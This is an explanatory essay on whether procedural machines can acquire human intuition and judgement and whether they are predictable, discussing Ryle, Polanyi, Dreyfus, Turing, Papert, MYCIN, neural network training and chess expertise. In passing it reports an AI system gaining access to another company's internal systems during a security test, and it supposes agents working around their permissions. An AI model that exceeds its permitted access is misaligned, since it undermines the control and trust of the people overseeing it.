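# Can machines acquire human intuition and judgement, and are they predictable because they follow procedures?

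## What does it mean to call machines procedural and predictable?

Since the first designs for computing machines, people have argued that because such machines only carry out procedures, they can never have the intuition and judgement of an experienced person or do anything their makers did not foresee. A procedure is a finite set of exact steps that someone, or something, can carry out without understanding their purpose. In long division, for example, a child who follows the steps correctly gets the right answer whether or not she knows why they work. Ada Lovelace wrote an early version of the argument about foresight in 1843, in her notes on Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine. The argument about judgement owes most to two twentieth-century philosophers, Michael Polanyi and Hubert Dreyfus. Lowney (2026) recounts in *The Rise of the Machine* that Dreyfus held that nobody can turn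 some human skills into the explicit instructions a computer needs.

Anyone deciding which work to give a machine, and how closely to watch it, relies on a view on whether this argument is sound.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a double conclusion:

1. Machines carry out procedures.
2. Whatever carries out a procedure is predictable.
3. Intuition and judgement are not procedures.
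4. So machines can neither acquire intuition and judgement nor surprise their makers.

Step 4 makes two claims. The claim that machines cannot surprise their makers follows from steps 1 and 2. The claim that they cannot acquire judgement is supposed to follow from steps 1 and 3, but it also needs the premise, rarely stated, that a machine which carries out procedures can only have abilities that somebody could write down as procedures. Step 3 is also ambiguous. It may mean that an experienced person does not go through a list of steps and could not write one, or that no procedure of any kind could produce the same assessments. The argument needs the second, stronger reading, but most of the everyday evidence for step 3, such as experts who cannot explain themselves, bears on the first.

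Many people still defend the claim that machines cannot acquire human judgement. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026), by a Berkeley philosopher and a co-author from an AI firm, concludes that people who work with AI must supply intuition and judgement "in ways no algorithm can automate". In January 2026 Effron, who advises companies on deals, wrote in *AI may transform business, but human judgment still guides decisions* that "judgment cannot be automated — at least not any time soon". Effron's forecast leaves open that judgement may be automated later, although he also calls it a uniquely human skill. Rousse and Scapini make a stronger claim because they rule out every algorithm, but part of their case is about what people ought to do, namely not turn judgement and answerability over to machines.

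Effron's evidence is weak. He describes a board that asked an AI model how much to offer for another business. He thought the model's price was low because the two chief executives had a fraught relationship, and the other side rejected it and later accepted a higher one. He concludes that human judgement could account for the relationship and the model could not. But he does not mention whether anyone had told the model about the relationship, and sellers reject opening offers for many reasons.

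Defenders of the view that machines cannot surprise us write more often in newspapers than in journals. In July 2026, during a security test, an OpenAI system gained access to the internal systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The National's editorial *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026) described the episode as an example of systems "behaving exactly as they were designed to – by us". May (2026), a newspaper reader who had worked alongside one of the early mainframes in the 1950s, argued similarly in *There is no rogue AI, only rogue program directors* that executives are responsible for what comes out of the machines because they direct the programming. Her letter is a better argument about responsibility than about prediction, since a company can be responsible for a machine's conduct even if nobody there foresaw it, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite he did not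 expect.

In a new book, *Turing's Mistake*, the computer scientist Peter Denning accepts something close to step 3 of the argument but not step 2. According to the publisher's announcement, Taylor & Francis' *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he thinks that machines cannot have the unspoken knowledge of human experts because nobody knows how to encode it. Yet he also expects artificial neural networks to form unspoken knowledge of their own that people cannot read, which he considers a danger.

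### A nurse and a monitor

An example that Rousse and Scapini take from Patricia Benner's 1984 study of nursing helps to define the terms. A novice nurse works through a checklist of vital-sign thresholds, medication times and charted symptoms. An experienced nurse responds to changes in a patient's breathing, colour or mood, and often notices that the patient is getting worse before the monitors show any change.

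Suppose a nurse looks in on a patient after an operation. Every number on the monitor is within its limits, but within a second or two she thinks he is getting worse. This is an intuition, a fast assessment of a situation that is reached without deliberate steps and usually built from experience. Carter's *Intuition in the Age of AI* describes intuition as recognition that comes before explanation. Under this definition, the nurse can be confident in her intuition and still be wrong.

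A student asks her what she saw. She mentions his colour and something about his breathing, but a student who checks for only those two things will miss patients she would have caught. She has tacit knowledge, which a person shows in what she does but cannot fully state. Its opposite is explicit knowledge, which people write down and pass on in documents. Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* draws this contrast and adds that somebody must put tacit knowledge into words before an AI system can learn or use it. This claim is a practical version of the argument's unstated premise.

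The nurse still has to decide what to do. The ward's rule is to call the doctor when a reading crosses a threshold, and none has. The only doctor on duty is busy with another patient, and the nurse may be mistaken. Judgement means deciding well in a particular case that no rule settles, which includes seeing what matters and when to set a rule aside. Effron instead stresses weighing values that a person cannot satisfy all at once. The economist Peter Klein, in Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* (2026), distinguishes making decisions within goals that others have set, at which he thinks AI excels, from setting the goals, which he reserves for people.

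Rousse and Scapini hold that a person with judgement makes good decisions, understands why a situation is going wrong, and is committed to the standards of her field. A machine that called the doctor exactly when it should might satisfy the shorter definition but would still fail theirs. Two people can therefore agree about everything such a machine does and still disagree about whether it has judgement.

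### How engineers make a learned system

Suppose the hospital wants a program to do what the nurse does. The older way is to write hundreds of rules by hand, such as sounding an alert if the pulse goes above 120 or if the oxygen level falls below 90 per cent. A programmer chooses each number and can give a reason for it. When an alert sounds, someone can look up the rule that set it off.

A learned system is a program whose behaviour is fixed mainly by training on data or by trial and error, rather than by hand-written rules. Most current ones are neural networks, which are very large arithmetic formulas. The input is a set of numbers, such as a patient's pulse, temperature and oxygen level, or the brightness of every dot in a picture. These numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by another number, called a weight, then adds up the products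 and passes on the sum, commonly after replacing a negative sum with zero. The last layer produces the output, such as a figure between 0 and 1 for the chance that the patient will deteriorate within twelve hours. Training changes the output by adjusting the weights, and a large model has billions of them. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so is the output.

Training needs examples and a measure of error. The examples could be the records of past patients, each with the readings and what happened afterwards. The measure of error turns the gap between the network's output and the true outcome into a single number, for instance the square of the difference. For each weight, the training program then calculates how the error would change if that weight grew slightly, and moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error:

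new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

A toy network with one weight shows the arithmetic of gradient descent. Its output is the weight times the input. If the input is 2, the weight is 0.3 and the correct answer is 1, the output is 0.6 and the squared error is 0.16. The squared error falls at a rate of 1.6 per unit increase in the weight, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight rises by 0.08, to 0.38. The output is then 0.76 and the squared error about 0.058. In a real network, the training program makes the same kind of adjustment to all the weights together and repeats it over many examples.

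The engineers choose the layout of the network, the measure of error, the step size and the data. Training sets the weights but produces no explanation of their values. To check whether the system is useful, the engineers test it on patients whose records they kept out of the training. Generalisation is how a learned system behaves on inputs that were not in its training data.

Reinforcement learning can train a system when there are no correct answers to copy. The system acts, a scoring rule rates the result, and the training program adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. A chess program can train this way by playing against itself, with a point for a win, without using any human games.

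Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Its error is usually measured as minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a lower probability means a larger error. If the text is "the patient is getting" and the next word is "worse", a network that gave "worse" a probability of 0.2 has an error of 1.61, and one that gave it 0.5 has an error of 0.69. To write, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

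Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning often follows. To make an agent, they run the model in a loop with tools. When the model's output contains a request to search the web or run code, a surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop continues until the task is finished or it reaches a step limit.

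*Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient*, a 2026 newspaper column in Mint, argues that words like "learning" and "agent" mislead people, because learning is only the fitting of parameters by gradient descent and an agent is only tool calls in a loop. This describes the machinery accurately, but "only" implies that nothing more is going on, which the description does not establish. It would also be accurate to describe the nurse's brain as cells that pass on electrical signals, but that would not tell anyone whether she has judgement.

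### Four senses of "predictable"

Step 2 depends on a word with several meanings. The weakest is deterministic, which means giving the same output whenever the input and the internal state are the same. A trained network with fixed weights is deterministic, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. A chatbot can be deterministic even if it answers the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, because the program that picks its tokens normally uses random-looking numbers generated from a starting value, and that value is part of the internal state.

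A system may also be knowable by running it, which is different from being able to forecast its output. *All Models Only Say What They Are Told To Say*, a blog post, illustrates the difference with a one-line formula in which each number is 3.987654321 times the previous number times one minus the previous number. The first hundred results look random, but every run yields the same hundred. Even with complete knowledge of the formula, the only practical way to find the 1,001st number was to let the computer calculate up to it. Changing the last digit of the constant from 1 to 2 moves the hundredth number from about 0.85 to about 0.46. The post concludes that every model, including AI, only says what it has been told to say. That is right in the sense that the model is deterministic, but the example shows that determinism may do little to help the person who wrote the instructions predict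 the output. Gavlak, a newspaper reader, made the same point in *No ghost in the machine*, replying to commentators who had tried to calm the public by stressing that computers are deterministic.

Running an agent with access to a hospital's records or another company's computers can cause harm, unlike evaluating a formula, because the run includes whatever the agent does there. Testing the agent first in a sealed environment helps to the extent that the environment resembles the real situation.

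Aggregate prediction means forecasting an average over many inputs, such as a model's error rate. Suppose the hospital's network was wrong for 4 per cent of several thousand patients outside its training data. The hospital can then expect about 40 errors in the next 1,000 patients of the same kind, and chance alone would seldom produce fewer than 28 or more than 52. That forecast would satisfy an insurer, but it does not identify which patients the network will get wrong. It also no longer applies if the hospital opens a children's ward and the mix of patients changes.

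Case prediction means forecasting what a system will do on a given input, or in a given kind of situation, before anyone has run it there. Examples include predicting whether a network will sound the alert for a particular patient, or whether an agent that cannot finish its task within its permissions will stop or look for a way around them. People who say that a machine cannot surprise its makers are claiming that the makers can predict such cases, and they usually cite determinism as support.

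### What each step depends on

Step 1 looks the safest because every computer runs a program, but it depends on the sense in which a trained network follows a procedure. The program that runs such a network consists mostly of multiplication and addition, and almost everything that distinguishes a good network from a useless one is in the weights. Step 2 depends on whether following a procedure makes a system predictable in any sense beyond being deterministic and, for learned systems, on how much of their behaviour anyone can forecast from their training. The second half of step 4 also raises the factual question of whether trained systems have done things that their designers did not foresee and, if so, why.

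Step 3 rests on philosophers' arguments that nobody could write judgement down as rules, and on psychologists' later findings about how intuition works and how far people can trust it. The unstated premise depends on whether a machine can learn, from examples or by trial and error, a skill that nobody can write down. Comparisons between current systems and human experts test the conclusion about judgement directly, but only once we have decided whether matching an expert's decisions is the same as having judgement.

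## Why was judgement thought impossible to write as rules?

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued that, even for people, doing something intelligently does not consist of knowing the right rules and following them. If it did, a hospital could get its experienced nurse's judgement into a machine by writing her rules down.

### Ryle's regress

He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent may memorise them all and still play stupidly, because he may not notice which maxim a position calls for or see how to apply it. If the clever player adds a maxim about when to use the others, the opponent has to apply that one well too.

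Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, turned this into a general argument, which philosophers now call Ryle's regress:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a rule for it, and does so intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself an act, which people can do well or badly.
3. So the person would first have to consider a rule about how to consider rules, and before that another, without end.
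4. Nobody could then ever begin to act intelligently. But people do, so the supposition is false.

The regress arises both when people choose a rule and when they apply it. A man about to swim out to someone who is drowning knows thousands of maxims, including cooking recipes and rules of logic, and something other than a further maxim must bring the right one to mind. Even the right maxim is too general to fit every detail of his situation. The nurse would have the same trouble with the rule "call the doctor if the patient's colour is poor". The nurse would still have to see that this patient, under this lighting, has poor colour, and a longer rule would reduce the need for that judgement but not remove it.

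Some philosophers reply that a rule can guide people without their consulting it, because the situation triggers their knowledge of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* answers that, if applying the rule takes no intelligence, it is no longer clear what the rule was supposed to explain. That may be a fair answer about people, but a computer's instructions are literally triggered. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a part of the computer called the control, whose construction ensures that it carries out the stored instructions correctly and in order. The control does not look up a rule about how to obey rules, so no regress begins. The regress shows that intelligent action must at some point rest on something that works without consulting a rule, and computers have such a thing just as nurses do.

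Ryle would not have called the control intelligent. He pointed out that a good clock keeps time and a circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but we reserve the word "intelligent" for people who can detect and correct their own lapses. He never claimed, however, that skills have no rules. He thought it was always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and cited Aristotle, who drew rules of reasoning from the way people already reasoned, and Izaak Walton, who did the same for fishing. His argument shows that knowing the rules is not enough for skill, but not that it is impossible to write rules that describe the skill correctly.

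### Polanyi on what people cannot tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the stronger claim that people cannot state much of what they know. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He observed that we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but usually cannot say how we do it.

Another of his examples, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. When a cyclist starts to fall to one side, he steers towards that side, and the curve brings him upright again. Polanyi gave the rule that, for a given angle of lean, the curvature of the path must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the cyclist needs a curve only a quarter as tight. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner from falling off.

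Polanyi explained such cases by where people direct their attention. A skilled person relies on many details while attending to the whole they make up. A pianist who starts attending to his fingers may stumble. Similarly, the nurse who tries to list what she saw is doing something different from when she looked at the patient, which may be why her list is so short.

But his two examples support different conclusions. Somebody can state the rule for riding a bicycle, and although a rider cannot calculate fast enough to use it, a robot could use it directly. Nobody in 1966 could state a working rule for recognising a face. Polanyi also discussed a police method in which witnesses build up a likeness by choosing from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. The witness communicates what he knows, though he still cannot say how he matches the pictures to his memory. People can therefore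 pass on knowledge by choosing among examples, even when they cannot put it into words.

### Dreyfus on relevance and context

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The programs he wrote with his colleague Allen Newell represented a problem as symbols and searched through possible steps, using rules of thumb, or heuristics, to decide which to try. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, compared the predictions with the results and found early success followed by stagnation in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960.

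Slow progress proves little by itself, but Dreyfus's explanation for it is the part of the paper that has lasted. He argued that before people can apply rules to an everyday problem, they have to decide which facts are relevant, and that nobody can write down how to make that decision.

Dreyfus's example was betting on horses. A program could use each horse's age, jockey and past performance, and he accepted that it might do better than an average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. A program that checks every possible fact for relevance will never finish, while one that works from a fixed list will sometimes miss the fact that counts. He thought people avoid this choice because they keep such possibilities at the edge of awareness, which he called fringe consciousness.

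An engineer might add a second program to work out which facts are relevant. Dreyfus replied that the second program would need its own way to tell which facts are essential. Unless the programmer supplied it, a third program would have to, and so on. This is close to Ryle's regress. Dreyfus thought people can stop the regress because they have needs. A person often starts with a vague sense that something is wrong and finds out what they needed only when some action relieves it, so nobody could give a machine all its goals as exact data at the start.

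Dreyfus also thought that the dependence of meaning on context was circular. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, whose meanings depend in turn on that word. The idea of "danger" in chess is circular in the same way. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced mate is possible, and some of those depend on which pieces are in danger. A human player makes the idea only as precise as the next move requires. Dreyfus argued that a program must either use a crude definition and play badly or refine the definition until it goes round in a loop.

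He was wrong about chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with a scoring formula that its makers had written and tuned largely by hand. Its definitions were crude compared with a grandmaster's understanding, but it made up for this with speed, applying them at the end of a very long search that covered up to about 200 million positions a second. This works in chess because the rules determine what can happen next. Nobody can list everything that might happen before a horse race, so Deep Blue's win does not refute the betting example.

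Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the last edition of a book that he first published in 1972 as *What Computers Can't Do*, named four assumptions behind the field's optimism:

- The biological assumption is that the brain works through discrete on/off operations, as a digital computer does.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying rules to pieces of information, even when people are not aware of it.
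- The epistemological assumption is that people can formalise all knowledge as rules, whether or not anyone follows those rules in practice.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which a program can store and use independently of the rest.

An engineer can do without the biological and psychological assumptions, because a machine doesn't have to do the nurse's job the way she does. Someone who wants to write down the nurse's knowledge will find it harder to give up the epistemological and ontological assumptions. The betting and chess examples both count against treating facts as separate, because whether a fact matters, and even what it means, depends on other facts.

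By 1992 Dreyfus could cite failed attempts to program computers to understand children's stories. They had failed because the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, had hoped cataloguing ten million facts would be enough. Dreyfus thought common sense consists mostly of skills for dealing with things and people, and he drew support from his brother Stuart's account of how learners outgrow the rules they start with. He called turning common sense into symbols a hopeless task, but admitted that nobody had proved it impossible.

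### Turing's distinction

Turing had answered a simpler version of this argument fifteen years before Dreyfus made it. In his example, drivers follow the rule of stopping on red and going on green, but a faulty traffic light may show both at once. A driver may decide that stopping is safest, and that decision may cause some further difficulty later. Turing agreed that it seems impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality, but he disagreed that this shows human beings are not machines.

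As he reconstructed it, they argued that if each man regulated his life by a definite set of rules, he would be no better than a machine, and that since there are no such rules, men cannot be machines. This is like arguing that because rain makes the street wet and it has not rained, the street must be dry, when someone may have used a hose. Something could likewise be a machine without rules by which it regulates its life.

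Turing distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour, which the argument treats as the same thing. Rules of conduct are precepts, such as "stop if you see red lights", which a person can be conscious of and act on. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature that apply to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Every machine obeys laws of behaviour, so if human beings obeyed none, they would not be machines. But the traffic-light example gives no reason to believe that they obey none. The only way to look for such laws is by scientific observation, and no amount of it would justify saying that there were none left to find.

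Turing used a small program to show that failing to find a law does little to prove that none exists. He had set it up on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, the machine replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to an untried number. An observer who gave up and declared that the machine followed no law would have been wrong, because it was following Turing's program.

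This leaves less for Turing and Dreyfus to disagree about than their reputations suggest, though it does not show that a person is a machine or help anyone build a machine with judgement. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain. He objected that nobody knew the equations, and that solving them even for the simplest reaction would take far too long. Both men doubted that anyone could list complete rules of conduct, and neither claimed that the brain is exempt from the laws of nature. Dreyfus also doubted that engineers had a practical way to produce intelligent behaviour without such a list.

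### Papert's reply to Dreyfus

Researchers at MIT took Dreyfus's paper badly. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft memo from the university's computing project, Seymour Papert (1968) accused him of getting almost all his facts wrong. Papert had also arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by their colleague Richard Greenblatt, which beat him. The memo is often unfair, but it contains two serious objections.

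Papert called one of Dreyfus's mistakes the superhuman human fallacy. Dreyfus had complained that a program which leaves out possibly relevant facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert was right that this does not distinguish machines from people, since any human who is not superhumanly well informed will also miss some facts. Most people at the racecourse, for example, do not know about the goldenrod. Dreyfus could still reply that a bettor who hears of the allergy will see at once that it matters, even if he had never thought of it before, while a program with a fixed list of factors will not.

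The other mistake was the unthinkable fallacy, by which Papert meant declaring a procedure impossible because one cannot think how it would go. He applied this to the circle in word meanings. If nobody could settle one meaning before settling all the others, he wrote, then nobody could solve these equations either:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Each unknown depends on the other, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. The program doesn't need the value of one unknown before it can find the other, because it works on the relations between them. He added that programmers routinely define a function in terms of itself without creating an endless loop. For example, the factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1, with the factorial of 0 set at 1.

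This refutes the claim that a computer cannot handle mutual dependence. It does less to show how a program could understand a conversation, because nobody has stated the relations among the words in ordinary speech as exactly as the two equations. Papert acknowledged that ambiguity was a serious practical problem for programs that dealt with speech, images and language, but he complained that Dreyfus had not explained where the difficulty lay.

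He also explained the early failures differently. He thought intelligence comes from having a great deal of knowledge and operations for using it, so an intelligent program would have to be large. The programs Dreyfus discussed were tiny. He asked whether a chess program plays badly "because it is a computer or because it is an ignorant computer". Over the next two decades, engineers partly tested this idea by giving programs as much specialist knowledge as they could extract from people.

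### What expert systems achieved

The result was the expert system, made up of if–then rules obtained from specialists and a general program that applies them. The best known is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious bacterial infections. It had several hundred rules. One was that if an organism is gram-positive (it keeps a particular dye), is spherical and grows in chains, there is evidence of strength 0.7, on a scale up to 1, that it is a streptococcus.

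MYCIN worked backwards from the question of which organism was responsible. It searched for rules that could settle the question, then for the facts those rules needed, and prompted the doctor for any that were missing. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, it combined them as a + b × (1 − a), so strengths of 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82. These strengths let specialists put a hunch into the program without claiming to be certain.

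*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Victor Yu and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten cases of meningitis. Each case had one recommendation from MYCIN and nine from people: five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident, a medical student and the doctors who had actually treated the patient. Eight outside specialists judged every recommendation without knowing where it came from. They rated MYCIN's recommendations acceptable 65 per cent of the time, while the five faculty specialists scored between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent.

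Eight judges rated each prescriber on ten cases, giving 80 ratings each, so MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings. It was probably about as good as the specialists, and the judges often disagreed with all of the prescribers. Still, choosing drugs for a very sick patient before all the laboratory results are in seems to require judgement, and a few hundred written rules were enough to do it at a specialist's level. This result counts against the view that rules are useless because experts can't fully explain themselves.

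But the test left out much of what a doctor does. Before MYCIN could start, a doctor had to recognise that the patient might have a kind of infection it covered, and then answer its questions about him. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, described the consequence in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but by then the patient might have died of the diarrhoea. MYCIN had no rules about the diarrhoea and no way to detect that it needed them. Dreyfus had predicted this kind of failure with his racehorse example.

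Hospitals never used MYCIN routinely, but a consultation required a long session of typing at a terminal, and nobody knew who would be liable for a mistake. These obstacles make its lack of use weaker evidence for Dreyfus's argument.

Getting the rules out of experts was a more general problem. Typically, an engineer interviewed an expert, turned the answers into rules and ran them on real cases. The expert then objected to some of the results, and the engineer added exceptions. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, a leading promoter of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck described how experts would confirm a textbook rule, then add that anyone who had seen enough cases knew it was not really true. At that point, they wrote, knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases".

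Even a successful system could be hard to keep up to date. XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out the parts and layout for customers' computer orders, was one of the period's great commercial successes. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed each year. This was true even though configuring computers is a well-defined problem, since the company that wrote the rules also made the parts.

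Papert was therefore right that more knowledge would take programs much further than Dreyfus expected. But expert systems did well where people had already defined a narrow task and decided what was relevant to it. Outside those limits, the list of exceptions kept growing, as one would expect from Dreyfus's account.

### Polanyi's paradox

The economist David Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, used the same difficulty, which he named Polanyi's paradox, to explain which jobs computers had taken over. To automate a task in the ordinary way, a programmer must first know the steps. Programmers can know the steps for bookkeeping and much repetitive factory work, but not for cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse or writing a persuasive paragraph, because the people who do these things cannot say exactly how.

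Computers did not simply replace the least educated workers first, partly because many of those workers' tasks could not be written as rules. Many clerical and production jobs in the middle of the pay scale consisted of steps that someone could write down, and their share of employment fell. The shares of professional and managerial work and of cleaning, care and other hands-on services grew. A cleaner faces a different mess in every room, and no programmer could specify all of them.

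Autor described two ways around the paradox, which he did not think set a permanent limit. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until written steps are enough, as they do in a warehouse laid out for robots, or they can let a machine infer the steps from examples. He was cautious in 2014 about how far the second method would go, but his argument does not rule it out, because the paradox is about tasks for which somebody has to write the program's steps.

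### Do the arguments apply to every machine?

These arguments and the history of expert systems give good reason to believe that nobody can write down everything an experienced person relies on. Concluding that no machine could have the same skill requires another, unstated premise, that machines can have only the abilities somebody could write down. Neither Ryle's regress nor Polanyi's examples support that premise.

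Dreyfus came closest to defending the premise, since he held that a digital computer can handle only completely explicit information. But Papert noticed that "explicit" can mean two things. In the equations above, x is definite as a symbol but has no definite value until the program finds one. Similarly, a computer given a photograph of a patient receives an exact number for the brightness of every dot, but nobody has told it, or could tell it, which patterns of dots make a face look ill.

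Papert also described a sealed machine that sorts cubes into two stacks. Observers who have no copy of its program try to work out how it decides. Papert thought they would easily find rough descriptions, but perhaps never the exact criterion. They might even conclude that no program could do what the machine does. Yet it runs a program whose instructions refer to neither cubes nor edges. The people who question the nurse are in much the same position. If they cannot find a complete rule in terms of colour and breathing, that shows only that no such rule is available in those terms. A procedure might still exist in terms that no nurse or doctor would recognise.

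If nobody can write judgement down as rules, a machine has to acquire it in some other way. In 1950 Turing had already suggested building a simple machine like a child's mind and educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described AI as divided from early on between a school that relied on logic and problem solving and another that relied on statistics and learning. Hubert's arguments targeted the logical school, and by 1992 he accepted that neural networks did not depend on the facts and rules he had attacked.

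Parts of Dreyfus's case still apply to a learned system. A network trained on racing records that give only each horse's age, jockey and past results cannot learn about the goldenrod, because two horses that differ only in their allergies have identical records and must get the same forecast. A human bettor with only those records would do no better, but he could go to the stable and look. Dreyfus's point about needs also applies. The measure of error used in training takes the place of a need, and engineers have to define it exactly before training starts, whereas people, if Dreyfus was right, often find out what they wanted only when they get it.

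## How does human intuition work, and how reliable is it?

An experienced nurse often cannot write down how she knows that a patient is getting worse, but psychologists can study such judgements without relying on her explanation. Much of what they know began with research on chess, where it is easy to tell who is skilled.

### Recognising patterns

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while choosing a move. Masters considered better moves than weaker players did, but not more of them. They could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for about five seconds.

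Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. (This is Herbert Simon, whose forecasts about computer chess Hubert Dreyfus had criticised.) Each player looked at a board for five seconds, then rebuilt the position from memory. When the positions came from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

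Chase and Simon's explanation was that the master saw groups of pieces, which they called chunks, where the beginner saw mostly single pieces, so he did not simply have a better memory. To find the chunks, they timed the gaps between one placed piece and the next, and counted a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of a few familiar kinds, such as a chain of pawns or the usual defences around a castled king. Remembering a particular game made little difference. In a further test with nine positions, he scored 83 per cent on the four whose games he recognised and 79 per cent on the rest.

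The study had only three players, and the master recalled more chunks than the others, which the simplest version of the theory does not predict. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, but they confirmed that the advantage is much larger on real positions.

Simon defined intuition in general as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein endorse this definition. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) compares the nurse's sense that a baby is ill with a small child's recognition that an animal is a dog. The child cannot say which features she goes by, and nobody finds that mysterious.

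Klein studied the commanders of firefighting crews. He and his colleagues found that most commanders thought of only one plan, though they had expected them to compare two. Recognising the type of fire brought a suitable plan to the commander's mind, and he then deliberately checked it by imagining carrying it out. If he saw a problem, he changed the plan, and he turned to another only if he could not fix the problem.

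Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study in which Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses who cared for newborns and could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it, but when the researchers took them through particular incidents, they described a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The signs became the basis of a course for new nurses. Careful questioning can therefore make some tacit knowledge explicit, although a list of signs can be useful without including everything the nurses respond to.

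### The Dreyfus stages

The other main account comes from Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who proposed in 1980 that learners begin with rules and gradually stop needing them. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, written by the philosopher B. Scot Rousse with Stuart, use driving as one of their examples:

1. A novice follows rules about things anyone can recognise, such as how much distance to leave at a given speed.
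2. An advanced beginner also responds to signs that only experience teaches, such as the sound of a racing engine or the tilt of another driver's head as he looks at his phone.
3. A competent driver chooses a goal, which makes some details matter and others not. On a curving exit road she considers her speed, the surface and the traffic, concludes that she is going too fast, and then works out how to slow down.
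4. A proficient driver feels at once that he is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off.
5. An expert has the same feeling and his foot comes off the accelerator without any decision.

A sixth stage, mastery, is for people who keep experimenting after their usual responses work well. Someone can also drop back a stage, as an expert driver does in a country where people drive on the other side of the road.

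Simon and the Dreyfus brothers both trace intuition to experience of many cases, but they disagree about what that experience produces. For Simon, it produces a large store of separate patterns, perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 in a chess master, which a program could in principle also hold. For the Dreyfus brothers, it produces a way of seeing a whole situation in which some things stand out and others recede. Rousse and Dreyfus add that learners get past the competent stage only if they care how things turn out, because joy at a success makes them more likely to see things the same way again and disappointment makes them less likely to. If this is all that emotion contributes, any process that strengthened successful responses and weakened unsuccessful ones could have the same effect. Ruling out a machine on these grounds would require showing that the feeling itself is necessary.

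The psychologist Fernand Gobet, who studies chess expertise, objected in 2018 that the Dreyfus brothers had ignored de Groot's evidence. The brothers had written that in normal conditions "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions; they do what normally works". But chess experts do work through sequences of moves, often at length. In *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's "The Future of Expertise"*, Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) replied that this was a caricature. They stressed that the brothers' claim was limited to normal conditions, and pointed out that their book has a section on experts who deliberate. They also quoted Stuart Dreyfus's earlier argument that strong masters still play at expert level with only ten seconds a move, so calculation cannot be crucial.

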